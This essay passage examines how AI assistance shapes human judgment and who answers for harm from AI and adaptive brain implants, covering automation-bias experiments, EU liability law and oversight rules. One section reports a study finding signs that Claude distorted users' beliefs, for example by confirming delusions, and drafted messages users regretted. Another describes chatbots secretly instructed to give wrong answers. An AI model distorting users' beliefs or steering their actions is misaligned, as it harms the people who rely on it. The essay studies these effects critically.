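An AI assistant can misrepresent a writer without changing her opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help, and had 11,091 readers judge the writers from the text alone. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they had used AI. The study measured the AI's influence on the text, not on the writers' beliefs. The writers objected to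 many of the distortions but preferred the AI-assisted version even when they knew about them. This is a problem for Maslen and Rainey's test, by which someone owns content she would endorse on reflection, because these writers endorsed a paragraph while rejecting part of what it conveyed about them.

### Adopting an answer without checking it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. To study the difference, they used puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

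In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles. A third worked alone, and the rest could choose to consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers | Followed the chatbot, if they consulted it |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71.0% | 92.7% |
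| Chatbot gives the wrong answer | 31.5% | 79.8% |

The alarming 79.8% figure measures how often participants agreed with the chatbot, not how much it influenced them. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach unaided, so many participants who appeared to follow it would have made the same mistake alone.

The accuracy figures give a better estimate of causal influence. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. Participants consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the answers they consulted it on, it lowered accuracy on those puzzles by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. In roughly 27 of every 100 consultations, then, the chatbot replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In about 50 more, the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer but would have been wrong anyway.

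None of these figures measures how carefully people thought. Shaw and Nave count following a wrong answer as surrender, but the person might have worked through the explanation and found it convincing. People's confidence doesn't indicate how carefully they thought either. Those with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

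In another experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them at once whether they had been right. When these participants consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Many people who follow a wrong answer can therefore find the error when they have a reason to look, though even the paid participants followed most of the wrong answers. The payment may have made them try harder, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so they cannot tell which mattered.

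### Doctors given right and wrong advice

AI errors can mislead even trained experts. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive correct suggestions and the other half to receive suggestions with serious errors planted in them. Those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial measured the causal influence of the errors on the physicians' reasoning, but it could not show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

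The effect of AI advice is easier to see when a doctor's first answer is recorded. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered, saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

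The cited sources helped when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong. The table shows the share of physicians who ended up with the right answer when they and the system had disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the system | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, system wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

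These physicians looked at the evidence and mostly chose the answer it seemed to support, rather than copying blindly. But being able to check an argument protects readers only if they can check it well enough to recognize a bad one. The researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive, so physicians may sometimes have seen support in a source because they already found the answer convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

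Having a second chance to answer seems to explain very little of why people change their judgments after seeing an AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, saw an AI's judgment, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. However, the AI's agreement may have reassured some people who would otherwise have changed their answers.

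The harm in practice depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so this harm occurred in one in ten of the cases where it was possible. A hospital that knew only the 0.2% figure might credit its pathologists' vigilance for a result due mostly to the model's accuracy.

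### Signs of influence in real conversations

Laboratory participants have little at stake and use an assistant that the researchers chose. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Several of them work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit those values. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time has an assistant write her comment to the authorities. If the comment does not reflect her position, her beliefs and values are intact but her action does not fit them.

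The researchers used a language model to classify the conversations, mostly by their *potential* for disempowerment, because a conversation seldom reveals what a person really values. In the most common severe form, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

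Sharma and colleagues found signs that Claude had actually distorted users' beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000, and their actions in about one in 5,500. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers regard these rates as lower bounds, because many people would never return to the assistant to express regret. The method also misses influence that people do not notice, the kind found in the autocomplete experiments.

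The rates could also overstate causal influence, because the study had no comparison group. Someone who sent a regrettable message with Claude's help might have sent an equally regrettable one alone. User satisfaction does not resolve this uncertainty, since people gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

### When following advice is a loss of agency

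If a doctor diagnoses a condition correctly in 80% of cases, a program does so in 95%, and she cannot tell which of its diagnoses are wrong, she will do best by following it every time. Her share of the decisions would be zero by the entropy measure, but her policy of relying on the program could be entirely her own and well founded, like her trust in a laboratory's blood tests. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, and Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Overriding the program does not prove good judgment either. *AI Consilium* cites trials in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

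To show that a doctor had lost agency, an investigator would need evidence about why she follows a program's advice and what would make her stop. If she learned that the program had begun to fail and still approved its diagnoses, her reliance would no longer respond to reasons. She might also accept its view of whether a painful operation is worth an extra month of life to a particular patient, even though its success at diagnosis is a reason to accept only its diagnoses.

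If she rejected the influence once she understood it, that would also count as evidence. The people who wrote with slanted autocomplete are a plausible case, because they had not decided to rely on the assistant and mostly did not know it had affected them. But the experiments would make a stronger case if the researchers had told users how they came to hold their new opinions and then asked whether they stood by them.

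Loss of skill has to be tested separately, when people work without the assistant. Kuhn and colleagues describe randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people did better while they had AI help, then did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Those who had mainly asked the AI for solutions (61%) declined from their own earlier test, while those who had asked for hints and clarification (27%) improved. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the difference to how people used the tool, since the two groups had started at the same level. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for solutions may have cared less about learning. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 observational study suggesting that regular use of AI during colonoscopies can erode doctors' performance without it.

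People can lose a skill without losing agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss is more serious when a person needs the skill to evaluate the AI's advice. A doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided cannot tell from the scan when to stop trusting the AI's draft.

### Did the software drive the doctor's judgment?

The doctor whose patient came to harm approved a draft after changing one phrase. This shows that the doctor agreed with the draft, but not whether they read it carefully. Four kinds of observation would provide more evidence of how carefully they read it.

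| Observation | Suggests that the AI component drove her judgment | Suggests that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Her view before she opens the draft | She has none, or drops it without checking anything | She had already reached the same conclusion, or changes her mind over a finding she confirms |
| Her view when the filtered-out scan is restored | She chooses a different treatment | She chooses the same treatment |
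| Her choice when only the recommended treatment changes | It changes with the recommendation | It stays the same |
| Her response to errors planted in other drafts | She approves drafts that conflict with the scans on her screen | She corrects them |

Her initial view doesn't depend on the draft, but it does depend on the filter and the ranking, which determine which scans she sees and in what order. To learn what she would have thought without any of the software, the hospital would first have to give her all the scans, unranked.

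Changing the software's recommendation is a fair test of a clinician's deference only if both treatments are plausible. If one is plainly wrong, she may reject it for that reason and still defer to the software in closer cases. But in a close case it can be sensible to let a reliable program settle the choice, so following the recommendation shows that it influenced her without showing that she gave up her judgment.

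The number of planted errors she misses means little unless we know how often she would make the same mistakes unaided. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. On the samples for which a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people working alone made errors 4% of the time. With the AI, the rate was 35%, or 32% for people warned about the risk of AI error. Nearly all of the errors made with the AI can therefore be attributed to its advice. In a later phase, the rates were 6% for people working alone, 24% for those with the AI and 15% for those with the AI who had been warned, so the warning seems to have made more difference by then.

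If the doctor knows the hospital plants errors, she will probably look harder than usual, as Shaw and Nave's paid participants seem to have done. An unannounced test would show her usual habits more accurately, but the hospital would have to use old cases or make sure someone caught the error before it reached a patient.

The results might be mixed. She might correct every planted error and keep her own view when the recommendation changed, yet choose a different treatment once she saw the missing scan. Her reasoning would be her own, but the filter would have determined the outcome by limiting the information she could reason about. If she approved drafts that contradicted the scans in front of her, the draft would be the more likely cause of her decision.

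The doctor's own account could fill some gaps. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people as they watched replays of themselves writing with an opinionated assistant. A replay could remind the doctor which scan she opened first and how long she spent on it, but she might still fit a plausible story to what she saw, especially now that she knows how the case ended. Knowing the outcome also prevents her from judging the missing scan as she would have on the day, so the hospital would do better to show the full set to similar doctors who have never heard of the patient.

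## Who must answer for the outcome

A limit on how high Parsons can set her stimulator would protect future clients, but it would not compensate the client whose savings she lost. Somebody has to answer for that loss, whether or not Parsons is to blame. With systems that learn, the worry is that it may be unfair to make anyone answer for such a loss.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this worry its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People ordinarily hold an operator responsible for what a machine does because she knows roughly how it will behave and can control it. If it misbehaves despite correct use, they hold the manufacturer responsible. But when a system learns as it runs, after some months neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that holding either of them responsible would be unjust. He also thinks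 it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expects a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

The learning stimulator that made patient X euphoric fits this description, but the doctor's filter may not. If the filter's maker trained it once and then froze it, engineers could run it on thousands of old cases and find that it leaves out a relevant scan in, say, one case in 500. They would then know what kind of harm to expect, though not which patient it would affect.

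Even when a system keeps learning, its makers may know enough to answer for it. The owner of a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but people still hold him responsible for keeping it. A company that sells a stimulator able to find new ways of lifting someone's mood could foresee that one of them might lift it too far. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests. It contains the cases where the developers tested properly, the risk was worth taking, and nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Nobody may be to blame in such a case, but the victim can still be compensated, because a rule about who pays does not depend on anyone having foreseen the harm.

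In *Beyond the responsibility gap*, Grübler (2011) argues that the case for a responsibility gap in the use of brain-computer interfaces is implausible. Grübler distinguishes between describing an event from the outside and interpreting it in the first person, and notes that even in simple cases, people count as responsible without causally controlling every detail. A cyclist who rides into a pedestrian is responsible even though she does not control each muscle fibre or the grip of her tyres. By the same reasoning, the user of a brain-controlled wheelchair could be responsible for hitting someone even though a decoder set the exact angle of the wheels.

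Kellmeyer and colleagues see a gap in responsibility when a person's decisions pass to an autonomous system. One of their examples is the implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. In observational studies, up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm had misread their heartbeat. The patient has no say in whether the device fires, so Kellmeyer and colleagues hold that she cannot be accountable for the consequences of a false shock. They find it unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the regulator should be accountable instead, and fear that responsibility may become too diffuse for anyone to be held accountable.

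These positions conflict less than they seem to. Grübler's argument applies only when the user can recognise an action as her own, such as driving a wheelchair. It does not cover a patient whose defibrillator misfires, because the patient has not done anything. It also shows only that a user can be responsible despite the machine's help, and leaves open who must answer for the outcome when the user is not responsible.

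### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Kellmeyer and colleagues suggest keeping the patient in the loop, for instance with a traffic light that warns epilepsy patients of seizures. A patient who sees a red light and stays on a ladder may be morally and legally accountable for what follows. Without the light, she bears some responsibility for having agreed to the implant, but none for a particular seizure. Kellmeyer adds in *Mind the accountability gap* that some patients may prefer to go without the light, because this spares them constant reminders of their illness.

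The light is a fair basis for holding the patient accountable only if its warnings are useful. Suppose it turns red on 20 days a month and a seizure follows on one of them. The patient cannot spend two thirds of her life away from ladders, bicycles and stoves, so she learns to ignore the light. If she then has a seizure while cycling and injures a child, the log will contain a warning she ignored. The manufacturer will have shifted accountability to her without making anyone safer.

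In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, even if she had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut, made the accident worse, and received much of the blame.

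The imagined doctor is exposed to blame in the same way. Her name is on the report, which shows no trace of the filter's work, and the people in Carro and Lagnado's experiments blamed the human more than the AI even when the AI gave the order. But Elish's argument is about where blame tends to go, and the nearest person is sometimes at fault. If the doctor knew that the filter set scans aside and never opened the folder where it put them, she would deserve some of the blame.

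### What meaningful human control requires

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) offers a test for whether anyone had enough control to answer for an outcome. The paper, written mainly with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, builds on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control and sets two conditions.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designed or operates the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold her to account for its effects. This sense of tracing differs from tracing blame to an earlier choice.

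Neither condition requires a person to approve each step. A pacemaker could satisfy both even though nobody supervises each pulse, while a workflow in which a doctor approves every draft could fail both.

In the doctor's hospital, the filter removed a scan that gave a reason against the treatment, so the only person who would have acted on it never saw it. One such failure does not prove that the tracking condition was unmet, because every system sometimes fails. An investigator would want to know whether the filter regularly drops such scans. The tracing condition looks further from being met, because the engineers may know how often the filter errs but think of themselves as suppliers who owe the patient nothing, while the doctor knows that she answers to the patient but not what the filter removes. The hospital could correct this by putting a named clinician in charge of the filter, teaching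 her its error rates, and giving her the authority to switch it off.

### Whom the patient should turn to first

A legislature could assign accountability to the doctor who signs, the company that designed the software, or the hospital that deployed it, or it could divide accountability by role.

| Who answers | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor who signs | The patient knows her, and she knows the case | She pays for a filter she could not inspect, and may avoid useful software |
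| The designer or the hospital | They chose how the filter works and can insure against its errors | Doctors may check drafts less carefully |
| Each party by role | Each pays for what it controlled | The patient may face three parties who blame one another |

*Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion of the national ethics councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy, compares models of clinician liability. Under its "deviance model", clinicians are fully liable for every decision, including the decision to rely on AI. Under the "reliance model", they are not liable for relying on trustworthy tools. The councils expect the deviance model to discourage clinicians from getting the full benefit of AI, and the reliance model to encourage overreliance.

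Italy has moved towards the first. Its law of 23 September 2025 reserves the final decision for the healthcare professional, who keeps ultimate responsibility even if the AI works with some autonomy. Patients therefore know who is responsible, but the rule is hard on clinicians whose software is opaque. A doctor's safest course is always to agree with a certified, highly accurate system because, as the three councils point out, if she departs from it and turns out to be wrong, she may face liability with no chance of passing the cost to the manufacturer.

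The councils propose giving clinicians enough information to challenge the system's reasoning. A doctor who missed an error in that reasoning could then answer for it as she would if she had missed an error in a colleague's opinion. This would help with the draft but not with the filter, because a doctor reading even a well-explained argument from the remaining scans would not learn about the scan the filter removed.

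For compensation, the councils recommend that the hospital be liable by default whenever harm depends on how its AI system functioned. The hospital could then recover money from the manufacturer, and from the clinician only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This is the most convincing of the arrangements because it gives the patient one party to claim from and leaves the division of liability by role for later. However, a hospital would have to pay at first even for errors it could not have detected, and a small hospital might struggle to recover the money from a large supplier.

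### The law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Under the new law, software is expressly a product, and its manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect, regardless of fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a product that is substantially modified by continuous learning counts as newly placed on the market, so an older implant could come under the new rules if learning changed it enough.

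The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

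These rules suit an opaque algorithm better than an adaptive implant. They still largely address identifiable defects in fairly stable products, but an implant can work exactly as its engineers intended and still harm its user because of how the device and her brain have adapted to each other. She would have to argue that a device able to adapt in that way was never safe enough. Unless national law excludes the defence, the manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, leaving a legal version of Matthias's gap.

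The Directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which remains a matter for national law. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive to adapt civil liability rules to AI, but it decided to withdraw it in October 2025.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These requirements are not yet in force, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

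Medical software and implants mostly belong to the second group, although a pending reform of the medical-device rules could change what applies to them. Systems already on the market will generally be exempt from the obligations unless their makers substantially modify them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

If Article 14 applied today, the doctor's software would arguably breach it, because she could override the draft but had no way to learn that a scan was missing. A breach would not by itself entitle her patient to compensation. But under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Oversight rules may therefore eventually help patients win claims for compensation.

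In the United States, a person injured by an approved implant may be unable to sue its maker. A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval, the usual route for high-risk implants. A patient can still sue if the maker violated the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bereitschaftspotential effect* (2021) observes that this makes the thoroughness of the agency's review more important, because lawsuits cannot act as the usual fail-safe.

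Under the Court's earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), this protection generally does not cover devices that reach the market by a quicker route, as substantially equivalent to an existing product. Most AI software for radiology takes that route. An American patient might therefore be able to sue the maker of the doctor's filter but not the maker of an electrode in her brain.

### New advice from ethicists and implant users

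The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on "neuro-AI" on 8 September 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group moves attention from individual devices to the infrastructure behind them, including data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices. era.gv.at's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists its five recommendations:

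- stronger protection under data law for brain data and for what others infer from it
- responsible development of AI models trained on brain data
- safeguards against disproportionate control when such data affect consequential decisions
- a European capacity to govern this infrastructure in the public interest
- a review of whether existing EU rules are adequate

The wider view matters for accountability. If a stimulator depended on a model trained on thousands of patients, an update that helped most of them could harm one patient, and an investigator who examined only that patient's device would miss the cause. But none of the five recommendations settles who would compensate the patient.

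People with implants have made more concrete demands. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026), based on a year of online discussions among implant trial participants, covers 13 areas and calls for a binding code of practice. Until one exists, it recommends that research teams turn its proposals into written plans with responsibilities, timelines and funding commitments. It also recommends that people considering a trial get help in judging which institution is responsible, what clinical support and financial protection it offers, and what will happen after the trial.

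According to Newsroom America's *Brain-Implant Trial Volunteers Publish Ethics Guidelines for Researchers* (2026), the coalition also wants participants to have access to their own brain data at any time and to be free to share it with their doctors despite embargoes or non-disclosure agreements. This demand is about privacy, but it would also give an injured participant evidence. Without the recordings, she could hardly show that her implant had changed her.

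Researchers should also maintain the devices for a reasonable period after a trial. *What happens after a neural implant study* reports that the United States has no uniform requirements to provide any services once a study ends, so nobody may be obliged to help a participant whose implant fails a year later. The recommendations are not binding, and they cover research, not devices that patients buy.

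### Applying the rules to the doctor

If the doctor works in the EU and her hospital installed the software in 2025, the old product liability rules would apply unless a later update had substantially modified the software. Her patient could claim against the manufacturer for a defect, and against the hospital or the doctor for negligence.

Whether the filter was defective is debatable. The three councils note that the law has traditionally understood a defect as a lack of safety, whereas a diagnostic system that misses a lesion lacks accuracy. They want defectiveness to include poor performance, and acknowledge that this would be a significant change. The new Directive moves slightly in that direction by requiring courts to consider whether a product whose specific purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. A stroke alarm would fit that description better than a filter meant to save time.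 The patient's lawyer might do better to argue that people are entitled to expect a medical filter to disclose what it has hidden.

The case against the doctor depends on what a competent colleague would have done. She probably met the standard of care if the screen gave no sign that scans were missing, but probably fell short of it if the screen displayed "3 of 4 scans shown" and she did not ask about the fourth. Either way, the case against the hospital is stronger if it introduced the filter without training its doctors or checking what the filter removed.

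If the manufacturer and the doctor both contributed to the harm, the new Directive would not let the manufacturer pay the patient less for that reason. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

### Applying them to a stimulator that leaves its plan

Suppose X's stimulator switched from its planned target to her reward circuits. In her euphoria, she drove much too fast and injured a cyclist. She had received no warning and could not adjust the device. On Kellmeyer and colleagues' view, she would have some responsibility for agreeing to the implant but not be accountable for this episode. A court would also ask whether she had noticed the change in herself before she got into the car.

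Under the new Directive, the cyclist could claim against the manufacturer for his injuries. X could claim for the euphoria only if it amounted to medically recognised damage to her psychological health. If she had also given away her savings, she might recover them as a loss resulting from that damage, but the Directive does not compensate purely financial losses.

In the United States, X's claims would depend largely on what the regulator had approved. Federal law would probably block claims about the device's design if the approved version allowed the algorithm to select the reward circuits for stimulation, though a claim might survive if the device had departed from that design. The treatment plan is separate from the regulator's approval, and X's doctors may have described to her a much narrower range of stimulation than the regulator allowed. Her best claim might then be against them,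 for obtaining her consent to something other than what she received.

### Records, consent and tests

The evidence that would resolve these cases has to exist before anything goes wrong.

| | The doctor's software | X's stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Records | All the scans, including those the filter removed; the version of the software; the draft and her edits | Brain recordings and stimulation with exact times; every change to the algorithm, and who authorised it |
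| Consent | The patient knows that software selects the scans and can ask for a doctor to see them all | X agrees to named brain targets and a maximum current, and the device cannot exceed either without new consent |
| Tests | Restore the missing scan and run the saved version again; show the full set to doctors who do not know the outcome | Feed the recordings into saved versions of the algorithm; if it is safe and X agrees, compare the old and new stimulation under supervision |

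Hospitals should keep such records for longer than the law will require. The AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a person injured by a defective product has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) proposes a small common dataset that begins before surgery and continues until the patient stops using the device. A new finding would trigger a set procedure for confirming it, attributing it to a cause, escalating it and recording the outcome. Tu finds that such evidence is now fragmented, and says the proposal needs trials at several centres and independent adjudication. A record of X's moods before the operation would be especially valuable, because without one the manufacturer could say she had always been impulsive.

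Broader consent is a poor substitute for a technical limit on the device. A form allowing the device to stimulate "any suitable region" would protect the manufacturer more than X, because she could not have imagined what she was agreeing to.

### Who pays when the cause stays uncertain

Even with good records, the cause may be uncertain. Suppose the hospital shows the full set of scans to 20 similar doctors, and 11 choose a different treatment. The best estimate is a 55% chance that the missing scan changed the outcome. A court that asks only whether this was more likely than not would award the patient full compensation. If 9 had chosen differently, the estimate would be 45% and she would get nothing, although a sample of 20 is far too small to tell the two apart. In certain cases, some legal systems instead award damages in proportion to the probability.

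If a claimant has to prove what caused her harm and cannot, she bears the loss. In the doctor's case, the councils' rule would usually place the loss on the hospital instead, because the hospital chose the software and can spread the cost through insurance. The parties could still dispute whether the harm depended on the software at all.

For X's stimulator, the manufacturer is the better candidate to answer for the outcome, since it controls the algorithm and holds most of the data. If she had received the device in a clinical investigation in the EU, the law would already require arrangements to compensate her for harm from taking part. But a small manufacturer may go bankrupt while its devices are still in people's heads. The councils therefore also discuss a no-fault model, in which developers or the companies that finance them take out insurance or pay into a fund, particularly for harm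 that arises from complex interactions with AI. Such a fund could pay both the cyclist and X without anyone having to establish whether the device, her brain or her own recklessness caused the crash.

A fund can pay X without anyone finding out why her stimulator changed its target, which would leave the next patient no safer. The fund could reduce this problem by covering only manufacturers that release their logs after an injury and by charging more for devices that lead to more claims.
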